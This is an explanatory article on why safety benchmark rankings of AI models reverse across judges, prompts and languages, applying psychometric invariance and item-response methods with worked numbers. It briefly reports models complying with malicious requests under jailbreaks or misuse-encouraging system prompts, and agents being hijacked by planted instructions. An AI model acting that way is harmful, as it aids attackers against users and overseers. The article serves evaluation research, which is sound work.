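# Rank reversals in AI safety benchmarks and what measurement invariance testing reveals

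## Benchmark scores, rankings and what counts as a reversal

A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use it to measure how an AI model behaves when, for example, someone asks it for help with a crime or tries to trick it into ignoring its instructions. Each model usually gets a single score, and people compare scores to argue that one model is safer than another. Researchers in interpretability, which tries to explain what goes on inside a model, rank their methods similarly. These rankings sometimes change when researchers run the test differently. A model that ranks above another under one judge or prompt wording can rank below it under a different one, even though neither model has changed. Psychologists have compared test scores across groups of people for decades, and can check whether a test measures the same thing in the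 same way for everyone, a property they call measurement invariance.

### From one prompt to one score

A benchmark consists of items, each a single question, prompt or task, such as a request for a phishing email aimed at a bank's customers. The harness, the software and settings that run the test, first wraps the item in a template. It may add standing instructions or a few worked examples, and it sets how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. The model then writes a response, and a scorer labels it safe or unsafe.

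The scorer for a multiple-choice question can be a simple answer key, but harmful requests rarely come with one. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, point out that nobody can observe harmfulness directly in text, so evaluators infer it from signs such as compliance with the request or usable detail. In practice, the scorer is usually a second language model, called the judge, that applies a written rubric and a threshold.

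Benchmarks can reasonably differ in what they count as "unsafe". Suppose the model answers the phishing request with a vague outline of what such emails contain. The outline would probably pass on JailbreakBench, one of five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared, because its scorer labels a response unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details. It would probably fail on ForbiddenQuestions, another of the five, because that scorer checks for any level of answer. HEx-PHI's judge scores responses from 1 to 5, so somebody has to pick a cut-off to turn the score into a yes or no (Khan and Hadfield-Menell chose 4).

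The harness repeats the procedure for every item, and the labels fill one row of a table that *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) calls the response matrix. The table has a row for each model and a column for each item, with one label in each cell. A model's score is normally the average of its row. If 28 of 400 responses are labeled "unsafe", the unsafe rate is 7%. Some benchmarks test agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In these benchmarks, each row represents a model together with its scaffold, the surrounding software that splits up the work and manages the calls. Truong and Koyejo warn that an ability estimated from such a row partly reflects the scaffold.

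The construct is the attribute that the average should capture, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. The average can also depend on the software used to run the test. In a small case study in *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through three widely used evaluation packages with the same nominal settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 percentage points on a test of truthfulness and 22.7 on a test of social bias. One package compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the full answers, while another compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. Li and colleagues therefore do not attribute the gap to any single setting. A reader who saw only the published score would not know that there was a gap.

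### From scores to rankings

Once several models have scores, they are easy to rank, and people repeat the ranking rather than the scores. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks the safeguards of four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them (reliably get around their refusals). The most expensive to jailbreak cost more than a hundred times as much as the cheapest.

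Developers publish their own scores in model cards or system cards, the documents that accompany a release. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists a violation rate of 0.30 on AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks for agents. Five months earlier, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) had listed 0.14 and 0.04 for two modes of the older model. The higher rate means that the newer model is less safe only if xAI ran and marked the test in the same way both times. The newer card does not include the judge or the prompt template used for its AgentHarm figure, and the metric's label changed from "answer rate" to "violation rate".

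Governments also use benchmark scores. Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that benchmark results increasingly inform risk assessment under the EU AI Act and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 NIST's AI centre, CAISI, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, took the evaluation as evidence that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". An 86-point gap would be hard to reverse by changing the judge, but many published comparisons rest on much smaller gaps.

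Seven benchmarks recur in the research on reversals. In the table below, the sizes of BBQ, HarmBench and AgentHarm come from Truong and Koyejo's inventory. The benchmarks are still in use. Anthropic gave BBQ its own section in a 2026 system card, and NIST has used AgentDojo to test how easily outsiders can hijack an agent.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common false beliefs | More truthful answers |
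| BBQ | 58,492 multiple-choice questions on social bias, covering 11 demographic categories | Fewer answers that rest on stereotypes |
| XSTest | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, to detect exaggerated refusal | Fewer refusals of harmless prompts |
| HarmBench | 400 harmful prompts in seven categories | Fewer harmful responses |
| AgentHarm | 176 malicious multi-step tasks for agents, such as fraud or harassment | More refusals |
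| AgentDojo | Agent tasks in four simulated settings (office work, travel, Slack, banking), with planted instructions that try to divert the agent | Fewer successful hijackings |
| MMLU | 14,042 four-option questions on 57 subjects; a test of knowledge, not of safety | More correct answers |

The last column matters for comparing rankings. A model that refused every request would score perfectly on HarmBench and very poorly on XSTest. Its drop in rank would reflect the different constructs the two benchmarks measure, not measurement error.

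### Regimes and reversals

A regime is the full set of conditions that produce a score: the prompts, the settings, the judge, the answer format, the scaffold and the language. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "evaluation protocol" for a similar idea. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders whenever they compare models, but says prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. The guidance mainly concerns capability tests and does not cover refusal testing, but its rule about scoring makes as much sense for safety. Two teams could still follow that rule, each using its own judge for every model, and publish opposite rankings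 of the same models.

To say exactly what "opposite" means, write s(A, r) for the score of model A in regime r, with higher scores meaning safer, and let

d(r) = s(A, r) − s(B, r).

A rank reversal between regimes r₁ and r₂ occurs when d(r₁) and d(r₂) have opposite signs. Li and colleagues use the same sign-based comparison and count exact ties separately. The size of the scores doesn't matter, so if a stricter judge takes 20 points off both models, every published score changes but the ranking does not reverse.

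xAI's card for Grok 4.20 happens to contain one. The company ran an automated audit in which a tool builds scenarios that put pressure on a model to misbehave. When the models worked as agents, Grok 4.1 cooperated with misuse at a rate of 0.24 and Grok 4.20 at 0.18, which puts the newer model 6 points ahead. With system prompts that override the usual instructions, the rates were 0.20 and 0.32, and Grok 4.20 was 12 points behind. xAI's explanation is that Grok 4.20 follows system prompts more faithfully, including those that encourage misuse. If so, the audit picked up a real difference in behaviour, and each ranking is right for its own conditions. The card gives no margins of error, though, so a reader cannot tell how much of either gap is noise.

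Near ties need separate treatment because noise alone can reverse them. A near tie is a pair of models whose scores differ only slightly, usually by at most one percentage point. On a benchmark of 400 prompts, one point is four prompts. If a model's true unsafe rate is 10%, its score on a random draw of 400 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a different draw could easily move the score by more than one point. Noise is a much less likely explanation when two models that stood ten points apart change places.

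Replacing the whole benchmark is the most drastic change of regime. DeepSeek reports that its V4 model is competitive with the leading American models across a range of benchmarks. In 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 on benchmarks that DeepSeek's report had left out, and found weaker performance on some of the reasoning and agent tests among them. These are capability results, but safety claims depend in the same way on who picks the tests. CAISI had at least committed to its benchmark suite before seeing any results.

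### Counting the pairs

Researchers often summarise the agreement between two rankings in a single number, which can hide a reversal. In a hypothetical example, four models, A to D, are scored under two regimes that differ only in the judge. Each score is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model handles safely.

| Model | Regime 1 | Rank | Regime 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 1 | 74 | 2 |
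| B | 88 | 2 | 81 | 1 |
| C | 71 | 3 | 60 | 3 |
| D | 52 | 4 | 35 | 4 |

Four models make six pairs. A pair is concordant if both regimes put it in the same order and discordant if they disagree. A beats C and D under both judges, B also beats C and D under both, and C beats D under both, which makes five concordant pairs. The remaining pair is A and B. Model A leads by 6 points in regime 1 and trails by 7 in regime 2, so this pair is discordant. Kendall's tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of all pairs:

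τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It averages 0 for unrelated rankings. Spearman's correlation has the same range but is calculated from how many places each model moves. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σδ²/(n(n² − 1)), where δ is a model's change in rank and n is the number of models. Here A and B each move by one place, which gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

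Both values indicate good agreement, but the two regimes disagree completely for a hospital that has already ruled out C and D and wants to know which of A and B is safer. In a longer list, the same disagreement lowers tau even less. With ten models there are 45 pairs, and if only the top two change places, tau is (44 − 1)/45, or about 0.96. Tau would be the same if the bottom two had changed places instead, which might matter to nobody. It weights all pairs equally, but readers almost always care about some pairs more than others.

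In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found that small format changes on MMLU, such as a different way of selecting the answer, could move models by up to eight places in a field of eleven. They report agreement as (τ + 1)/2 rather than τ itself, which equals the share of concordant pairs when there are no ties. They call a shift major when this figure is 0.75 or below. A figure of 0.75 corresponds to a τ of 0.5 and means that a quarter of all pairs have changed order.

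Averages of rank correlations can mislead in a similar way. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares model rankings across 56 benchmarks and includes a check against HELM, Stanford's established evaluation suite. It excludes four benchmarks that were sensitive to formatting, reports a mean Spearman correlation of 0.74 on the remaining ten, and describes this as strong agreement. The check covered three models, so without ties each correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. A mean of 0.74 therefore implies that on at least two of the ten benchmarks some pair of models was tied or in a different order.

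### The same problem among people

Psychologists met this difficulty when they began to compare people across languages and cultures. Suppose a team translates a vocabulary test from English into Korean, and the Korean speakers score lower on average. They may know fewer words, or the translator may have replaced an everyday English word with a rare Korean one, making the item harder for Korean speakers with equally large vocabularies. We can't tell which from the averages alone. Psychologists concluded that a comparison is fair only if people with the same level of the trait have the same chance of any given score, whichever group they belong to. An item shows differential item functioning if it is easier for one group than for another, even among people with the same level of the trait. Truong and Koyejo apply this idea to AI. A model that reasons well in English may do badly on Korean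 questions because it lacks the knowledge of Korean history or law they require, rather than because its reasoning is poor.

In a benchmark, models take the place of people, and the groups can be model families or the regimes themselves. Measurement invariance requires more than equal treatment. An evaluator can give every model the same prompts and use the same judge, but the judge may still misread the way one developer's models phrase a refusal. Those models would then score as less safe than others that are equally likely to refuse.

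## How measurement invariance and differential item functioning are tested

Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental traits, usually start from a definition that William Meredith published in 1993. Let X be the scores on a set of items, η the latent trait (the unobserved quantity that the items should measure) and g the group. A test is measurement invariant if

P(X | η, g) = P(X | η)

for every group and every level of the trait. If we already know how much of the trait someone has, learning which group they belong to does not help us predict their score.

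Measurement invariance allows groups to have different averages. One developer's models may actually refuse more harmful requests than another's, and a good test should show that. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) treats invariance as a necessary condition for comparing populations. It isn't sufficient, because a test can measure the wrong thing in the same way for every group.

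### The four steps

Nobody can observe the trait, so nobody can check the definition directly. Researchers instead assume a model of how the trait produces scores, and test whether its parameters are the same in every group. In the factor model, the score on item j is

xⱼ = τⱼ + λⱼη + εⱼ.

The intercept τ is the expected score when the trait is zero. The loading λ is how much the expected score rises with each unit of the trait, and ε is random error.

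Suppose a judge grades the safety of answers to one prompt from 0 to 10, and for one family of models the intercept is 4 and the loading is 1.5. A model from this family with a trait level of 2 has an expected score of 7. If a second family has an intercept of 3 and the same loading, an equally safe model from that family has an expected score of 6, and the one-point gap is the same at every trait level. If the second family instead has the same intercept but a loading of 1, its expected score is one point lower than the first family's at a trait level of 2, equal at 0 and half a point higher at −1.

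The standard method, multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, fits the model to all groups at once. "Confirmatory" means researchers specify in advance which items depend on which trait. They then add equality constraints in steps and stop when the fit becomes clearly worse.

| Step | What researchers hold equal across groups | What they may compare if the step holds |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of traits, and which items depend on each | The general structure only |
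| Metric (or weak) | Also the loadings | How the trait relates to other variables, such as its correlations |
| Scalar (or strong) | Also the intercepts | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict (or residual) | Also the variance of the errors | Averages as before, now with equal measurement error |

The configural step would fail if one model family's refusals of hacking and chemistry prompts rose and fell together, while another family's depended on two separate tendencies. The two families would then have no common trait to compare. Claiming that one group of models is safer on average requires passing the scalar step. D'Urso, De Roover and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scale length does matter* that many researchers skip the strict step because it does not affect comparisons of trait averages.

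### Deciding whether a step holds

At the configural step, researchers look at how well the model fits. The comparative fit index (CFI) sets the model against a baseline in which the items are unrelated to each other:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀).

Here χ² measures the distance between the pattern the model implies and the pattern in the data, df is the degrees of freedom, and the subscript 0 marks the baseline. A perfect fit gives 1, and D'Urso and colleagues cite .95 as the usual threshold for a good fit. A second index, RMSEA, measures misfit per degree of freedom. Values up to .05 indicate a good fit, and values from .05 to .08 a fair one.

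At the later steps, the change in fit matters more than the fit itself. Extra constraints nearly always raise χ², and a chi-square difference test shows whether the rise is larger than chance would produce. This test rejects invariance over trivial differences when the sample is large and misses serious ones when it is small. Researchers therefore also check that CFI falls by no more than .01 and RMSEA rises by no more than .015. *Determinants of higher education teachers’ intention to use technology-based exams* takes these limits from the methodologist Fang Fang Chen.

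The chi-square test and the change in CFI can disagree. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) used a language model to simulate survey respondents and compared simulated men with simulated women. Constraining the loadings to be equal lowered CFI only from .954 to .953, well within the usual limit. But χ² rose by 36.9 for 19 extra degrees of freedom, which is significant at the 1% level, so under the chi-square test alone the analysis would have stopped at the metric step. Constraining the intercepts to be equal then lowered CFI by .021 to .932. That drop is about twice the usual limit and makes any difference between the two groups' averages hard to interpret.

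Few questionnaires pass every step, so researchers often look for the items responsible and let their parameters differ. Van de Velde, Weijters and Levecque (2026), in *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS*, surveyed 237 Belgian primary-school teachers in January, March and June 2021. On a five-point scale of negative feelings, the loadings were stable but the intercepts of two items fell, from 2.51 to 2.14 for "scared" and from 2.60 to 2.28 for "distressed". A teacher with the same overall level of negative feeling therefore gave those two words lower ratings in June than in January. The researchers let the two intercepts vary and held the rest equal, which is called partial invariance. Simulations suggest that averages remain comparable if at least two items per trait are invariant.

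Whether the teachers' answers failed the scalar step depends on the cut-off. CFI fell by .008 and RMSEA did not change. Van de Velde and colleagues treated the fall as a failure because they used a stricter limit of .005, which Chen proposed for small samples, but it would have passed under the .01 rule. Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, found that a limit of .002 worked well in simulations, while *Validation of the French fear of missing out (FoMO) scale* accepts a fall of .02, ten times as large.

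No single cutoff is likely to work in every setting. McNeish, in *Dynamic Measurement Invariance Cutoffs for Two-Group Fit Index Differences*, reviews evidence that the popular cutoffs do not transfer well. In D'Urso and colleagues' simulations, the RMSEA rule wrongly rejected equal loadings more than 10% of the time when the scale had only five items. *Fit Index Criteria for Multisample SEM with Ordinal Data*, a 2026 conference paper, warns that cutoffs derived from continuous scores often work poorly when answers fall into a few ordered categories. This warning is relevant to safety benchmarks because their labels usually have two categories.

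Sample size is another obstacle. *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* reports simulations in which the .002 limit gave adequate power with 800 respondents but detected only large failures of invariance with 400. Studies of AI models rarely include more than a few dozen models, many of them closely related. A more basic problem, according to Hayduk (2016) in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, is that researchers often move on to the later steps without properly testing the configural model. If that model is wrong, a small change in fit at those later steps means little.

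Some social scientists reject the requirement of measurement invariance. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes a dispute between the political scientist Christian Welzel, who considers strict invariance too restrictive, and Bart Meuleman, who replies that ignoring it distorts conclusions. Part of Welzel's argument is that when a group's average is close to the end of a scale, its members barely differ from one another, so correlations between items shrink and the loadings appear to change. The tests would then penalise the traits on which groups differ most. Welzel would rather check whether scores correlate as expected with outside measures. Meuleman's side answers that such correlations already assume comparable scores. Welzel's objection probably applies to some safety benchmarks, because models that refuse almost every prompt leave little variation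 to analyse.

### Testing one item at a time

Factor analysts usually test a whole scale at once. Someone repairing a benchmark needs to know which prompts are at fault, and most of those prompts have only two outcomes, pass or fail. Item response theory (IRT) deals with both. In its two-parameter model, the chance of passing an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the latent trait. The difficulty b is the level of the trait at which the chance of passing is one half, and the discrimination a determines how steeply the chance rises around that point.

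An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if this curve differs between groups. In the hypothetical example below, passing means refusing a harmful request. For family A, the prompt has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0. The last two columns give alternative curves for family B.

| Trait θ | Family A | Family B, if the difficulty is 1 | Family B, if the discrimination is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
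| −1 | 27% | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 88% |

If only the difficulty differs, family B is at a disadvantage at every level of the trait, which psychometricians call uniform DIF. If the discrimination differs, the less safe models in family B do worse than their counterparts in family A and the safer ones do better, which is called non-uniform DIF.

The parameters correspond to those of the factor model. For an item scored pass or fail, analysts assume an underlying continuous response, and a threshold replaces the intercept. D'Urso and colleagues show that discrimination equals the loading divided by the standard deviation of the error, and difficulty equals the threshold divided by the loading. These formulas are exact for a version of IRT that uses a normal curve, which has almost the same shape as the logistic curve. Unequal discrimination is therefore a failure of metric invariance,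 and unequal difficulty with equal discrimination is a failure of scalar invariance. Since the loading appears in both formulas, changing it alone can also change the difficulty.

Logistic regression is a simple way to test for both uniform and non-uniform DIF. The analyst uses a model's estimated trait to predict whether it passes the item, then adds the model's group as a second predictor, and finally adds the product of group and trait. If adding the group improves the prediction, the item has uniform DIF, and if adding the product improves it further, the DIF is non-uniform. Item-level tests generally assume configural invariance, so finding no DIF is not evidence that the groups share a trait.

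### A Mantel-Haenszel example

The Mantel-Haenszel method is older and needs no fitted curve. It compares the groups only within bands of similar ability. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, sorts models into three such bands. An invented example with two bands shows the arithmetic for a single prompt.

| Ability band | Family A passes | Family A fails | Family B passes | Family B fails |
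|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Higher | 9 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

In the lower band, family A's odds of passing are 8 to 2, or 4, and family B's are 4 to 6, or 0.67. The ratio of the two is 6. In the higher band it is about 3.9. To combine them, multiply A's passes by B's failures in each band, divide by the 20 models in the band, and add up the results. Then do the same with A's failures and B's passes, and divide the first sum by the second:

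α = (8×6/20 + 9×3/20) / (2×4/20 + 1×7/20) = 3.75 / 0.75 = 5.0.

This is the common odds ratio, which would be 1 if models of similar ability had the same odds of passing regardless of family. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, converts it to a "delta" scale by taking the natural logarithm and multiplying by −2.35, which gives −3.78. The minus sign means the prompt is harder for family B. ETS treats absolute values below 1 as negligible and values of 1.5 or more as large, so this is a very large effect.

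The result is also uncertain. With 40 models, the usual significance test gives a χ² of about 3.0, below the 3.84 required at the 5% level. A benchmark with hundreds of prompts has the opposite problem of false positives, because a few prompts will show large gaps by chance. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* therefore simulates data without DIF, records the largest gap among the items in each simulation, and uses the 95th percentile of those gaps as its strictest cut-off. The method can also miss non-uniform DIF, because the advantage can switch from one group to the other between bands and cancel out in the total.

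### Anchor items and purification

All of these tests match models on ability, but they estimate ability from the same prompts they are testing. A prompt that is unfair to family B slightly lowers B's estimated ability, which makes the matching less accurate for every other prompt. If all the prompts were equally unfair to B, no analysis of the scores could distinguish this from B's models being less safe.

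Researchers deal with this by choosing anchor items, which they assume work the same way in every group, and using them to put the groups on a common scale. One way to find anchors is purification. The analyst starts with all the items, flags those with DIF, re-estimates ability without them, and repeats the test. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) runs three such rounds, but it uses its "anchor" items to rescore models, not to link scales. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses a shortcut, anchoring a maths benchmark on the 63 of its 250 problems whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages.

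Purification can also fail outright. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of 16 base models on 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. Almost every prompt behaved differently in at least one language, and purification left no anchors. They instead used the 40 prompts with the lowest average DIF as anchors, and allowed even those to vary slightly.

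To check this choice, Zhang and colleagues simulated data in which they knew which prompts had DIF. When half of the prompts had it and the bias ran equally in both directions, only 4% of the selected anchors were faulty. When all the bias ran in one direction, 60% were faulty, which is worse than picking prompts at random. The method tended to rate the biased prompts as more consistent across languages than the unbiased ones. With a mixture resembling their real data, 27% of the anchors were faulty, but they had estimated that mixture with the same anchors, so this result only checks consistency.

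### Model families or regimes as groups

In the worked example the groups were model families, but they can also be regimes, such as two judges or ten languages. An item then has DIF if changing the regime makes it harder by more than the average shift across items. A judge who is equally strict about every prompt shifts all the scores but creates no DIF.

When the groups are regimes, the same models appear in every group, so ordinary multi-group tests, which assume separate samples, do not apply. A model whose developer trained it on a well-known jailbreak will probably resist that prompt under both judges, for reasons unrelated to its general safety. Treating the two results as coming from different models ignores the pairing and produces incorrect margins of error. Repeated-measures statistical models avoid this problem. Van de Velde and colleagues, for example, questioned the same teachers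 three times and let the errors for the same item correlate across occasions.

For a single item, the simplest paired analysis is McNemar's test, which uses only the models whose result changes. Suppose 12 models pass a prompt under the first judge and fail it under the second, while three do the reverse. The statistic is (12 − 3)²/(12 + 3) = 5.4, which is larger than chance would normally produce. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses tests of this type to find questions that models will answer in Chinese but not in English, or the reverse. It does not call the result DIF because the test does not adjust for a latent trait. Without that adjustment, the 12-to-three split could reflect a second judge that is stricter on every prompt rather than a difference specific to this one.

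Zhang and colleagues' IRT model does make the adjustment. It gives each configuration one level of safety for all ten languages, plus a correction for each language. It then splits the difficulty of a prompt into its difficulty in English, the general effect of the language, and a remainder for that prompt in that language, which is the DIF. They fitted the model to 1.9 million responses and found that 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, contrary to the usual finding that safety training weakens in languages with little training data. The 22 included all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

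A large remainder may come from a defect in the test or from a real difference in the models' safety between languages. Native speakers traced some of the largest remainders to severe mistranslations. Other prompts were translated perfectly, and on those the models may really be less safe in that language. Comparisons of judges are easier to interpret. If two judges grade the same stored responses, any difference must come from the scoring, because the models' behaviour is the same.

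### Personality questionnaires and language models

Researchers began applying invariance testing to language models largely through personality questionnaires. Most of these measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. These questionnaires include reverse-keyed items, for which agreement indicates less of the trait. For example, a person who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted".

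Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. They then had each model fill in a 60-item questionnaire as 100 invented characters and fitted the standard five-trait structure to the answers. CFI ranged from .24 to .58, depending on the model and on whether it could see its earlier answers. A multi-group analysis makes sense only if the factor model first fits within each group, since equality constraints cannot improve a bad fit. Sühr and colleagues therefore did not test whether loadings or intercepts were equal across groups. Standard reliability coefficients did not reveal the poor fit, as they ranged from .70 to .96, values usually considered acceptable.

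Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, explain how both results can occur together. They write an answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, k is +1 for a normal item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, and b is the respondent's bias towards one end of the scale whatever the question. The trait pushes the two kinds of item in opposite directions, and the bias pushes them in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation between respondents' averages on the two kinds, the bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic differences between respondents. For neuroticism, ρ was −.82 among 20,993 people and +.68 among 56 language models, which gives shares of 9% and 84%. Across all five traits the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

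This kind of bias makes a questionnaire look reliable when all its items are keyed in the same direction, because a respondent who always favours the high end answers consistently. Across 29 scales and tasks, the models' apparent consistency fell almost linearly as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose (r = −.95). The problem also affects models newer than those Sühr and colleagues tested. Commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, had about half the average bias of open-weight models but still more than twice that of the average person.

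A set made up entirely of harmful prompts has the same weakness, since refusal is always the right answer, although Meyer and colleagues did not study safety benchmarks. Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as those in XSTest, serve as reverse-keyed items if the analyst examines both sets together.

Other studies found failures at the configural or metric step. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reworded two questionnaires and found that four models' results generally changed more than people's did. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave models varying amounts of information about real people, up to their earlier survey answers, and asked the models to answer as those people. On the first of two questionnaires, one model reproduced the five-trait grouping of items whatever information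 it had, while the others often reproduced it only partly. No comparison between people and their simulated twins reached metric invariance, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that such tests are irrelevant because human samples often fail them too. The objection has some support, since human answers to a similar questionnaire in Sühr and colleagues' comparison reached a CFI of only .71 on the five-trait model. But when each trait was divided into three narrower facets, human answers reached .90, while no language model exceeded .61. Meyer and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss because the correlation has opposite signs in people and in models, a difference that does not depend on a fit cut-off.

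Questionnaires about human traits may not suit language models, but one designed for them also performed poorly. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and gave them to 25 models 30 times each. Contreras found five traits in the responses, and nearly the same five when analysing the two halves of the data separately. Confirmatory fit was still poor, with a CFI between .53 and .65. Human raters then judged the models' answers to ordinary requests, and their ratings had an average correlation of only .09 with the models' self-descriptions. The correlation was −.14 for guardedness, the trait closest to refusal. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while the raters placed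 it almost two standard deviations above the average.

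## Which failures of invariance can reverse a ranking

A benchmark can fail both the metric and the scalar step between two regimes and still rank the models in the same order in both. This follows from the factor model, in which a model with trait level η has an expected score of τⱼ + λⱼη on item j. Adding up the items in regime r gives the expected total

E(S | η, r) = Tᵣ + Lᵣη,

where Tᵣ is the sum of the intercepts and Lᵣ is the sum of the loadings. The expected gap between models A and B is therefore

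Lᵣ(η(A) − η(B)).

When two models are compared in the same regime, the intercepts cancel out of the difference between their expected totals. As long as the loadings are positive, the model with more of the trait therefore has the higher expected total in every regime.

Suppose A has a trait level of 2 and B a level of 1.5. Under a lenient judge, the intercept T is 40 and the loading L is 20, so A scores 80 and B scores 70. Under a stricter judge, T is 30 and L is 10, so A scores 50 and B scores 45. A leads under both judges, even though the intercepts and loadings differ. But the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, so noise can more easily obscure it.

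For pass-or-fail items too, if the chance of passing each item never falls as the trait rises, neither does the expected total (Koopman, Zijlstra and van der Ark, 2025, *Assumptions and Properties of Two-Level Nonparametric Item Response Theory Models*). The common IRT models all meet this condition. Inferring the trait from the total is harder. For items with more than two score levels, such as ratings from 1 to 5, *Stochastic Ordering Using the Latent Trait and the Sum Score* (Hemker, Sijtsma and colleagues, 1997) gives counterexamples in which a higher total does not reliably indicate more of the trait.

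When Recht and colleagues rebuilt two well-known image recognition test sets in 2019, the models' accuracy changed considerably but their ranking stayed the same. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, caution that such stability holds only among models with the same training data, which competing language models rarely share.

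The derivation assumes that noise is negligible, one trait drives all the items, the item parameters are the same for all models, both models run in the same regime, and a model's trait level does not change with the regime. A ranking can reverse only if at least one of these assumptions fails or the loadings are negative, for example because someone entered the scoring key backwards.

### Noise

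Suppose A is truly one point safer than B, and the measured gap has a standard error of 3 points. That is about right for two models with unsafe rates near 24%, each tested on its own sample of 400 prompts. A then comes out ahead with probability Φ(1/3) ≈ 0.63, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two regimes have independent errors, the order flips between them with probability

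2 × 0.63 × 0.37 ≈ 0.47.

Two identical models would swap ranks half the time, so this ranking is only slightly more reliable than chance. The probability of a swap falls to about 9% with a true gap of 5 points, and to less than 0.1% with a gap of 10.

A study of reversals therefore needs a baseline for how many would occur without the change being tested. *RankShift* (2026) compares 16 systems for reading documents and finds that 16.7% of page-level comparisons reverse within one family of scoring protocols. It uses that rate as its baseline to test whether switching to a different family produces more reversals.

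*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because the benchmark contains one set of questions rather than another, equally good set. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only prediction noise. A team that runs the same 400 prompts ten times and reports the spread of the ten scores has measured only prediction noise, so its error bars will be too narrow for any claim about harmful requests in general.

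### A paired test for a score gap

Two models that answer the same prompts tend to fail on the same ones, and a paired test uses this overlap. For each prompt i, let dᵢ be A's score minus B's. The test divides the average difference by its standard error:

z = d̄ / (sd(d) / √N).

Here is an invented result for 400 prompts.

| | B safe | B unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A safe | 280 | 30 |
| A unsafe | 14 | 76 |

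Model A is safe on 310 prompts and model B on 294, a gap of 4 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 3.0 points and a z of 1.3, which is not significant. The paired standard error is 1.6 points because the models disagree on only 44 prompts, and this raises z to 2.4, above the usual threshold of 1.96. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a gap must typically reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test and 8 in a paired one. Combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

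A reversal is established only if the gap between two models is significant in both regimes and has opposite signs. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) applies this rule to 15 pairs of models and finds 7 significant reversals between languages. In one, GPT-4o led GPT-5.4 by 35.6 points in English and trailed it by 11.3 in Spanish. The analysis uses the two languages, out of eight, that show the strongest reversal. It corrects for testing 15 pairs but not for this choice of languages, so it probably overstates the significance of the reversals somewhat.

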